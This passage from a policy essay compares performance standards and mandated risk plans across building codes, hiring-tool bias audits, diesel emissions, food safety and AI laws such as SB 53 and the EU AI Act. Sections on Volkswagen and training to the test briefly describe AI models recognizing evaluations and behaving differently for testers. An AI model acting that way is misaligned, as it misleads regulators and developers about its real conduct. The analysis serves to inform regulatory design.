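An article in the trade magazine Building Today disputes this, arguing that none of the leaky buildings complied with the code. The binding part of the code was its performance statements, but it also came with "acceptable solutions", which were ready-made designs for simple buildings. The one for exterior cladding covered three types of wall only nominally and did not effectively cover windows. For anything more complicated, architects were supposed to use their own skill to meet the performance statements.

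If the magazine is right that the code required the correct result and builders failed to deliver it, that defends the code's wording but not the system of regulation. An inspector can check whether a builder has used a prescribed type of flashing around a window. Without a prescribed design or a measured test, the inspector has to predict whether an unfamiliar wall will keep out rain for decades. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also criticizes weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code and unclear responsibility for identifying failures. As a result, the people able to change the rules could easily miss the lessons of the first leaks.

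A duty to answer political questions "fairly" has the same weakness. Compliance is hard to check, because a developer and its critics can disagree about whether the assistant complies, and neither can point to a result that settles the matter. A more precise test would help, but it might measure something other than fairness.

### Bias figures without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to measure bias in certain automated tools but doesn't require any particular result. An employer that uses such a tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor examine the tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

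The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 every year and comply with it, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

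Even the published figures can mislead. When a tool gives applicants scores, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's rate is 0.92 times the men's, which suggests little disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the women's interview rate is only 0.33 times the men's. Gerchick and colleagues criticize the audits for using metrics that do not represent how employers use the tools.

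They also found that missing demographic data could hide violations of the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, while another 100 applicants do not state their sex. If those 100 were all women and the tool advanced 25 of them, the true ratio would be 0.7.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers, of which 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. The others had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only when it is used in certain ways, such as when its score outweighs every other criterion or overrules human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether they use it that way. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot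 tell whether the employer was required to have one.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 distinct audit reports collected, 96 percent were above 0.8. This could mean that the tools show little bias, but employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. The law's maximum penalty works out to $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.5 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination claim.

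The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor a bias audit, according to a reprint of the comptroller's newsletter on 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

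The law therefore fails the choice condition on the central question, because the city council never decided how much disparity is too much. It also fails the check condition, because outsiders often can't tell which employers must publish. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository and a standard format for audits, which would be fairly cheap. Finding employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt would cost more, because inspectors would have to examine how each company makes hiring decisions, including how much weight its managers give the software.

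### Training for the test

A developer that knows the test can work only on the tested behavior, without deceiving anyone. Coglianese sees nothing intrinsically wrong with a firm meeting a standard in the way that suits it best, but this may serve the public less well than the regulator intended.

In the 1990s, American truck engines passed a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. After some time on the road, their onboard computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive, which increased pollution. Seven companies sold 1.3 million such engines, which emitted up to three times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The companies denied installing illegal "defeat devices" and settled for $83 million. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017),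 a history of the episode, argues that the freedom that makes performance standards attractive also encourages firms to look for ways to pass the test while frustrating its purpose.

TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) points out that nitrogen oxide emissions from new generations of cars rose for a long time even as European limits on diesel cars became stricter. Tightening the legal limits failed to control pollution on the road.

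A developer could train an assistant on the 150 topics in a published even-handedness test until it passed on nearly every pair of prompts. If the legislature then replaced the requirement of equal help with a ban on opinions, the developer could retrain the assistant on the same topics and pass again. Both times, its answers on a topic outside the test, such as a new referendum, might hardly change. The legislature would determine how the assistant answers the test prompts, but not necessarily what most users read.

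Training for a test sometimes has broader effects. When Tice and colleagues added examples of well-behaved AI to pretraining, the models also behaved better in situations that the examples did not cover. Training a model for balance on abortion and gun control might therefore make it somewhat more balanced on the referendum too. To find out how much, a regulator would need prompts that the developer did not use for training.

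The regulator could use prompts that the developer hasn't seen, and replace them regularly. If an assistant passed 97 percent of the published pairs but only 85 percent of comparable secret ones, the developer had probably trained for the published test. Writing and checking new pairs would cost money every year, and scores from different years would be harder to compare. Prompts also stop being secret once the regulator sends them to a developer's servers, unless the developer can't tell them from ordinary traffic or the regulator runs the model on its own computers.

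Secrecy also keeps citizens from challenging the value judgments that test writers make when they choose the questions. A developer could fairly complain if it lost its license over a question it had no chance to dispute. The regulator could publish the scoring guide and the rule for selecting topics, keep only the wording secret, and release each year's prompts after use. Developers could then prepare for the value being tested without memorizing the questions, though they might still neglect topics that the selection rule excludes.

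### Volkswagen's two modes

An assistant might also answer the same questions better for testers than for the public. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

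The discovery of Volkswagen's deception began with researchers outside the government. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, hired West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drive them around San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on the project, put its funding at about $69,387. The deception had lasted nearly seven years, according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

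Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't by themselves prove cheating. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Daniel Carder, who led West Virginia University's emissions center, said he would not be surprised by road emissions three to four times the laboratory level. Hills, traffic and weather all affect emissions. In a later analysis of European diesel cars built before road testing began, however, the ICCT found "suspicious" emissions in 77 to 100 percent of tests and vehicle averages, and considered these a sign of likely defeat devices. That conclusion depends on the ICCT's own threshold for what an engine without a defeat device would emit.

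Assistants can behave differently in use than in tests for innocent reasons too. Coglianese and Crum note that slight changes in a prompt can produce different responses, and users will word things in ways no tester thought of. Models can also sometimes recognize a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that the rate at which one model did so rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental run.

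This failure damages the check condition most directly, because the public sees a passing score that does not describe the product it uses. American law already banned defeat devices when Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that fit the description. A ban that depended on intent would work less well for a model that learned in training to treat testers differently without anyone planning it. A legislature could instead hold the developer responsible for any large gap between the model's behavior in tests and in use, whatever the cause, but the regulator would then need to measure that gap.

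### Testing on the road

After the scandal, the EPA announced it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks. In January 2016, the European Union began road tests with portable equipment, at first only to monitor new types of diesel car. Valverde Morales, Clairotte and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles*, conclude that the road test forced manufacturers to fit effective exhaust treatment, including particle filters. TU Dresden, using roadside measurements from 2013 to 2023, credits road testing with finally bringing diesel emissions into line with the requirements. However, Concawe (2020), a fuel-industry research body, notes that very high speeds, slow congested traffic and cold weather could still challenge the emission controls of cars that pass.

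For an assistant, a road test could mean examining a random sample of real conversations. OpenAI did this when it estimated how often ChatGPT's responses showed political bias, but it chose the sample and the grader itself. A regulator that wanted 1,350 political conversations would need to draw about 135,000 at random if one in 100 were political, or 1.35 million if one in 1,000 were. To find the political ones, a person or program would have to read every conversation drawn, including those about illness, debt and marriage. Removing names would only partly protect users, since people often identify themselves by what they describe.

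Real conversations also don't come in matched pairs. A supporter of gun control may ask for a speech while an opponent asks for statistics, so a difference between the answers may reflect the requests rather than bias. Sampling works better for faults that show in a single answer, such as an expressed opinion or a missing crisis referral, but it finds them only after users have received the answers.

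Testers could avoid both the privacy problem and the lack of matched pairs by opening ordinary accounts and sending matched requests through the public app. This is the closest equivalent to testing a car in traffic. It would cover fewer situations than a sample of real use, and testers would have to make their accounts look ordinary, perhaps by chatting about recipes and homework between the political questions. A law might also have to protect testers from developers whose terms of service forbid such accounts.

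Each of these methods requires a decision about how large a gap to accept. Europe's laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer. Under the schedule in ICCT (2016), regulators allowed new models to emit up to 2.1 times that amount on the road, or 168 milligrams, from September 2017, and up to 1.5 times by January 2020. If a legislature set a limit of 5 uneven pairs in 100 and left the allowance to a regulator, a multiplier of 2.1 would raise the limit in ordinary use to 10.5.

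## How mandated risk management works

Bacterial contamination in meat, like bias in an AI assistant, is hard to measure. For most of the twentieth century, American meat inspectors examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which can't detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but they cover only a few samples, and perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In the 1990s, regulators began requiring food companies to find and control such risks themselves, under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP).

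*Management-Based Regulation* explains when mandated risk management makes sense. A regulator can prescribe a technology fairly cheaply if firms are similar and their methods change slowly. It can set a performance standard if it can measure results cheaply. When it can do neither, the firms usually know much more than the regulator about what could go wrong, and requiring them to plan makes use of that knowledge. AI seems to fit this description, since its uses vary widely and people disagree about how to measure results such as even-handedness.

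### A tuna plant's plan

Suppose a plant stores and packs tuna. If the raw fish gets too warm, bacteria can produce histamine, which makes people ill and survives cooking. Under HACCP, the plant draws a flow chart of each step the fish goes through after it arrives and lists the hazards at each one. It then chooses its critical control points, which are the steps, such as cold storage, where it can eliminate a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level.

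For each control point, the plant sets a critical limit, such as 4°C for the storeroom, and decides how to check it, such as by reading a thermometer every hour. If a reading is 9°C, the plant must keep any spoiled fish off the market, find and fix the cause, and take steps to prevent a repeat. It must also keep records and evaluate whether the whole plan is working.

The firm sets the limits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes guidance on limits it would probably accept, but a firm may use a different limit if it can show scientifically that it is adequate. Canadian fish processors need approval for their plans before they start work, but American ones don't. Regulators can still act against a firm later if its plan falls short of the rules or it ships contaminated food.

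An AI developer could follow the same steps to stop its assistant from giving suicidal users information about methods. It could treat post-training and the output filter as control points, set a limit of one failure in 1,000 test conversations, check a sample every week, and withdraw any update that exceeds the limit. But staying within that limit would give the developer less assurance of safety than a sound limit gives a fish plant, because food scientists know much more about how temperature affects histamine than anyone knows about how a score on test conversations relates to harm among users.

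Other industries have this problem too. *Summary Assessment*, the last chapter of the National Academies' study of high-hazard industries, recommends tracking near misses and other warning signs. It adds that these signs may not correlate closely enough with major accidents to support enforceable limits, but can still help a regulator see whether its rules are having an effect.

### A plan that nobody has to carry out

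HACCP requires a company to follow its plan, but the Massachusetts toxics law only requires it to write one, so a factory could identify a safer solvent, file the paperwork and keep using the old one. A state-authorized planner must certify that the plan meets the state's criteria. The law treats the plan as confidential business information, so the public can't read it and neighbors can't use it to press the factory to change.

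The law assumes that some companies will find changes that save them money. This is plausible, since a company that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they identified. That figure doesn't show how much those projects achieved, or whether the companies put off the expensive ones.

The state's regulations require only a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using less. Federal rules on chemical accidents are much more specific. They list the situations that a plant's operating procedures must cover, including startup, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections, and require refresher training for workers at least every three years. Inspectors can enforce little when a duty is vague, but each added detail removes some of the flexibility that made planning attractive.

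### How large the penalties must be

Coglianese and Lazer model the decision as two steps, planning and implementation. Suppose a developer would spend $2 million to study how its assistant handles conversations about self-harm, and the safeguards in the resulting plan would cost another $5 million, net of any benefit to the company. The law imposes one penalty for not planning and another for planning but not implementing. The developer's choice depends on each expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

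| The developer's choice | Cost to the developer, in $ millions |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Expected penalty for not planning |
| Plan, but don't implement | 2 + expected penalty for not implementing |
| Plan and implement | 2 + 5 = 7 |

A developer that has already spent $2 million on a plan will spend another $5 million to implement it only if the expected penalty for not implementing it is more than $5 million. Before planning, the developer compares the full $7 million cost of obeying the law with the cost of doing nothing, so the expected penalty for not planning must be more than $7 million. If the regulator catches only one violator in ten, the fines must exceed $50 million for not implementing and $70 million for not planning.

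Raising only one penalty can backfire. Suppose a developer would spend 2 on planning and 5 on implementing the plan, and the expected penalties are 6 for not planning and 3 for not implementing a plan. The developer's cheapest option is to write a plan and shelve it, at a total cost of 5. If the regulator then raises the penalty for not implementing to 10, obeying the law would cost 7 and doing nothing would still cost 6, so the developer would stop planning as well.

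Massachusetts does not need to penalize companies for failing to implement their plans when implementation pays for itself. Suppose planning costs 2 and a company expects it to lead to savings of only 1, when the savings would be 3. Without a law, the company would not plan. An expected penalty of just over 1 for not planning is enough to make it plan, and once it discovers the savings, it will carry out the plan for its own benefit.

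Requiring companies to carry out the measures they identify can also discourage them from looking for problems. In another of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a measure that costs $2 million and benefits only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to take it, the expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000. A developer might similarly avoid studying whether its assistant makes lonely users more dependent on it if a bad result would require an expensive redesign. The law therefore has to require companies to study such problems as well as fix them.

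### Duties on AI developers

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. After release, it must use monitoring data to look for new risks. Coglianese and Crum point out that the developer must also consider the knowledge and training of the people who will use the system. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify an acceptable level, so the developer makes this judgment first. The developer must also test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, which resembles setting a critical limit in a tuna plant.

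Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act defines broadly enough to include serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply.

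The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter is the closest of these texts to HACCP. A developer that signs it must write a framework, identify and analyze risks, set acceptance criteria for each risk, and go ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria. The criteria must include measurable tiers of risk, usually based on the model's capabilities. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation comes closest to value-laden behavior, since it covers using a model to distort the beliefs or conduct of large numbers of people. It would probably not cover an assistant that summarizes one side of a tax debate slightly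 better than the other.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as help with making weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. Each developer chooses its own thresholds for considering a capability dangerous. It can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

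New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Hochul dropped that ban and brought the act close to California's, so a developer must instead write, publish and follow its own framework. New York's deadline for reporting safety incidents is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

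| Duty and date of application | Who names the risks | Who sets the acceptance criterion | Who reviews the plan | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9: December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Developer, within health, safety and fundamental rights | Developer | Usually the developer, with an outside body for some systems | National authorities can order a system off the market |
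| AI Act, Article 55: August 2025 | Developer, within the Act's definition of systemic risk | Developer, since the article sets no level | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission can restrict or recall a model, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter: voluntary, from July 2025 | The Code names four, and the developer must look for others | Developer | AI Office, with outside evaluators in many cases | The developer, under its own criteria, and the Commission under the Act |
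| California, SB 53: January 2026 | Legislature | Developer | No advance approval; the public can read the framework | No advance approval; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act: January 2027 | Legislature | Developer | No advance approval; a new state office oversees developers | No advance approval; the attorney general can seek penalties |

The two American acts name their risks more precisely than the EU does, but those risks have little to do with contested questions. A developer could fully comply with either act even if its assistant promoted a political party. The EU's Article 9 would cover a hiring tool that disadvantages women, since discrimination affects fundamental rights. In every row of the table, the developer sets the acceptance criterion, which may affect who makes the value choices.

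The penalties also differ greatly. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. If a promised safeguard would delay a release and cost the company $20 million in sales, a single fine would not make the promise worth keeping, even if the state were certain to find out. The company might still keep its promise to protect its reputation, or because it expected several fines. For breaches of Article 55, the EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, so even a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum would mean an expected penalty of €60 million.

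### Inspecting a plan

High penalties do little good if inspectors can't recognize a bad plan. In the early years of HACCP, the FDA visited each fish processor only once a year and looked at one line of products. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could check only the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it.

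The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw, but they were mostly qualified to check whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had not completed their hazard analysis. Two of the largest inspection offices estimated they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

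AI regulators have one advantage over the FDA, which is that only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A regulator could therefore read every framework closely and even approve each one in advance, as some offshore oil regulators do with safety plans. It would need staff who understood the models well enough to notice when a framework leaves out a hazard. Article 9 will cover far more companies, so its regulators may be in much the same position as the fish inspectors.

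Companies also have a reason to leave hazards out of their plans if an inspector is unlikely to find them, especially if they would be expensive to fix. Yet the regulator relies on the company's plan because the company knows its own hazards best. One critic of HACCP argued that there was little to deter firms from falsifying their records while employees who exposed them had no legal protection. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act, which makes omitting a hazard riskier for the developer.

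Coglianese and Crum suggest requiring outside audits, which could help. They speculate that an outside review of one company's plan might have prompted more night-time testing before its self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. But an auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator has to check the auditor as well as the company.

### Effects on pollution and illness

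The simplest evidence compares conditions before and after a rule. The share of meat and poultry contaminated with *Salmonella* fell by about 10 to 60 percent after HACCP began, depending on the product. But the same reform included performance standards for *Salmonella*, so planning may not account for the whole decline. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but the federal process safety standard dates only from 1992. Massachusetts companies cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41 percent in the 1990s, and the state's toxic emissions fell by 87 percent. But emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, including some without a comparable planning law.

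A better design compares regulated firms with similar unregulated ones over the same years. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, did this with data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants, after 14 states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals. Plants under these laws reduced their releases more than other plants did and were more likely to take steps to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that the reduction was nearly 60,000 pounds larger than at comparable plants.

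That is good evidence that planning laws can work, although the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar programs, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Some firms also cut their use of a chemical to just below the level at which a planning law applies, which may not reduce the overall risk much. A pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another, so a total in pounds doesn't measure the harm avoided.

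Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year, and conclude that its benefits compare favorably with its estimated cost. They used data on food-borne illness from 1998 to 2008 and a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group that a rule does not affect from the change in the group that it does. The FDA expected the rule to cost $23 million a year after the first year, according to the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*. That is between $45,000 and $50,000 per illness prevented, or less if many illnesses are missing from the official data.

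A performance standard may explain much of this success. Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations* recounts that the government's scientific advisers recommended HACCP together with a "5-log reduction", which means killing 99.999 percent of the relevant microbes. The final rule included this requirement. The Mercatus Center's author, a critic of the rule, argues that pasteurization, not HACCP, was the real solution. Minor and Parrett estimated the effect of the whole rule, so their result doesn't show how much the planning contributed. An AI law that required only a plan might achieve less.

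Coglianese and Nash reviewed four studies of efforts to improve environmental management, some voluntary and some imposed by customers, and found results ranging from clearly positive to nonexistent. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, those that had adopted a management system because a customer required it reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than facilities without one, but no significant difference in other areas, including air and water emissions. Management systems may mainly help with problems caused by poor coordination and do less where a company has to make a large investment.

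It is much less clear whether the gains last. A company may make the cheapest improvements under its first plan, leaving less to gain from later ones, and staff may come to treat the yearly review as paperwork. Coglianese and Crum say that plans may need continual updates to prevent this decline. The effect could also grow, because lessons from a plan may not reach a company's engineers until they design the next product. A single average, such as 60,000 pounds or about 500 illnesses a year, doesn't show whether the effect shrank or grew. The National Academies concluded in 2018 that there was still a lack of systematic research on how well different types of regulation work in different conditions.

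These studies also had the advantage that almost everyone wants less *Salmonella* and fewer toxic releases. Researchers could repeat Bennear's study on AI developers by counting missed crisis referrals, since most people would agree that fewer misses is an improvement. To study political even-handedness, they would first have to choose a measure, and the same risk plans could look successful on a test of whether a model expresses political opinions but harmful on a test of whether it helps people equally across political views.

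## Who chooses the values under mandated risk management

A developer that writes a risk plan for even-handedness also has to choose a measure, and a law that requires only a plan lets the developer choose it. The argument that mandated risk management therefore hands value choices to companies has three premises:

1. Nobody can manage a risk without deciding what counts as harm and how much of it to accept.
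2. The laws that require risk management leave much of this open.
3. Developers fill the gap.

If all three premises are true, developers choose the values. The first holds almost everywhere. The second applies much more to some laws than to others, and the third leaves out standards bodies, regulators and courts, which can also decide what the law does not specify.

### What to count and how much to accept

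The first premise is easy to overlook in the case of the tuna plant, because nobody disputes that histamine poisoning is bad. Someone still has to decide how many illnesses would justify the cost of colder storage. An AI developer often also has to decide what counts as harm. If a developer trying to reduce harm in conversations about suicide counts only answers that give information about methods, its easiest safeguard is to end every such conversation immediately. That safeguard could increase the harm it measures if it also counts leaving a distressed person with nobody to talk to.

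How much harm to accept is just as contested. Suppose two developers each estimate the yearly chance that their model will help cause an accident that kills 1,000 people. One accepts a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 and the other up to 1 in 100,000. The first therefore accepts an average of up to one death a year, and the second up to one death a century. The first developer might reply that doctors use its model to save far more than one life a year. That may be a good reason, but the patients who benefit may not be the people at risk, and neither group had a say in the decision.

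Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that AI standards should state acceptable levels of risk and measure them against real-world alternatives instead of zero risk. This is sensible, since no assistant could meet a standard of zero risk. But someone has to choose the alternative. An assistant that talks to suicidal users might look safe compared with a search engine but dangerous compared with a trained counselor.

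### What the laws settle

Legislators themselves defined quite precisely what counts as harm under California's SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists dangers including weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks or crimes such as murder or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The act excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Because the deaths or injuries must come from a single incident, an assistant whose bad advice contributed to 60 separate suicides would not pose a catastrophic risk under the act.

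They decided much less about how much risk to accept. The act covers risks that are "foreseeable and material" but gives no probability at which a risk becomes material. Developers set their own thresholds, so one that accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk and one that accepts a 1 in 100,000 risk could probably both comply. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions of covered models and developers, but the act sets up no similar review of developers' thresholds.

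Article 9 of the EU's AI Act leaves more open on both points. The developer is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the fundamental rights the article protects can conflict. For example, a company might need to collect more personal data to check whether its hiring tool discriminates, but the article doesn't settle how much privacy applicants should give up for that.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, however, the developer must describe and justify its acceptance criteria and say which safeguards it would need at each risk tier. It must also say whether input from governments or other outsiders influences its decision to go ahead, though it could apparently answer that none does.

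### How companies shape the law they must obey

Long before AI laws existed, Bamberger (2006) described the same pattern in *Regulation as Delegation*. He wrote that agencies increasingly rely on the judgment of the companies they regulate, in areas from financial risk to data security. Rules on risk often set broad goals and give companies wide discretion over what those goals mean and how to meet them. He argued that monitoring and threats of punishment, the usual enforcement tools, are poorly suited to overseeing this judgment. An inspector can tell whether a developer tested its model, but has a harder time showing that the developer was wrong to accept the result.

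The sociologist Lauren Edelman went further in *Working Law* (2016), a study of American civil rights law. Statutes against workplace discrimination were ambiguous, so employers designed their own policies and grievance procedures. Judges came to treat the existence of these procedures as evidence that an employer had complied, often without looking closely at whether they worked. Employers thus helped define what the law required of them.

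Something similar may be happening with AI. Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organization, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first company framework for managing catastrophic AI risks in 2023. Eleven other companies adopted similar ones, and these served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many competitors already followed. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If most companies adopted lenient thresholds, a court might regard them as normal.

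The comparison is limited because Edelman's evidence comes from employment law, and SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, too recently to show how judges will treat developers' frameworks. Legislators who copy existing practice also know that at least some companies can follow it.

### The European standards

In Europe, private standards bodies could fill part of the gap. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that these bodies write at the European Commission's request. A developer that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that much of the real rule-making would happen in these bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights and are hard for civil society groups to influence.

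Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino (2023) criticized the draft Act's approach to acceptable risk. They considered its requirement that developers reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable, because a developer can nearly always do a little more. They preferred a reasonableness test that openly weighs costs and benefits. Since such judgments need public legitimacy, they also wanted detailed guidance from regulators and input from the people affected.

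The standards are late, and the Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025 the two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopted exceptional measures to try to finish the most important ones by the end of 2026. The delay was one of the main reasons for postponing the duties on high-risk systems.

A finished standard may not specify how much risk is acceptable. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set the level. If the AI standard does the same, the developer will decide. If it does set a level, a technical committee will have chosen it. Yoo favors flexible processes with many kinds of participants, and standards that vary by industry. Wider participation might make a committee's choice more legitimate, but legislators still wouldn't have made it.

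### A pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what can happen when a developer sets its own acceptance criteria. Earlier versions described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

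The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. In a later update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

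The old pledge was weaker than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote contained an escape clause. In the first version, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Many readers nevertheless took the pledge as binding, and thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on risk.

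SB 53 had taken effect less than two months before the change. When it announced its compliance plans, Anthropic had written that the law ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". But the pledge was in a policy that the company calls voluntary. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and the voluntary policy expressly does not adopt the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. The state could perhaps argue that the policy also counts as a framework under the act, which defines the term broadly, but the separate document makes that argument harder.

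SB 53 would probably not have preserved the pledge even if the compliance framework had included it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain threshold without a particular safeguard. If it releases one anyway, it breaks the law. But if it removes the promise on March 1 and releases the model on March 2, it can comply by summarizing its risk assessments at release and publishing the new framework, with a justification for the change, by March 31. The act gives nobody the power to reject the justification.

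A law of this kind therefore makes a developer follow the current version of its framework, but it doesn't stop the acceptable level of risk from changing. The Code of Practice is somewhat stricter, because a framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art" after an update. But the state of the art depends partly on what other developers do, so that standard could also fall if developers generally weakened their frameworks.

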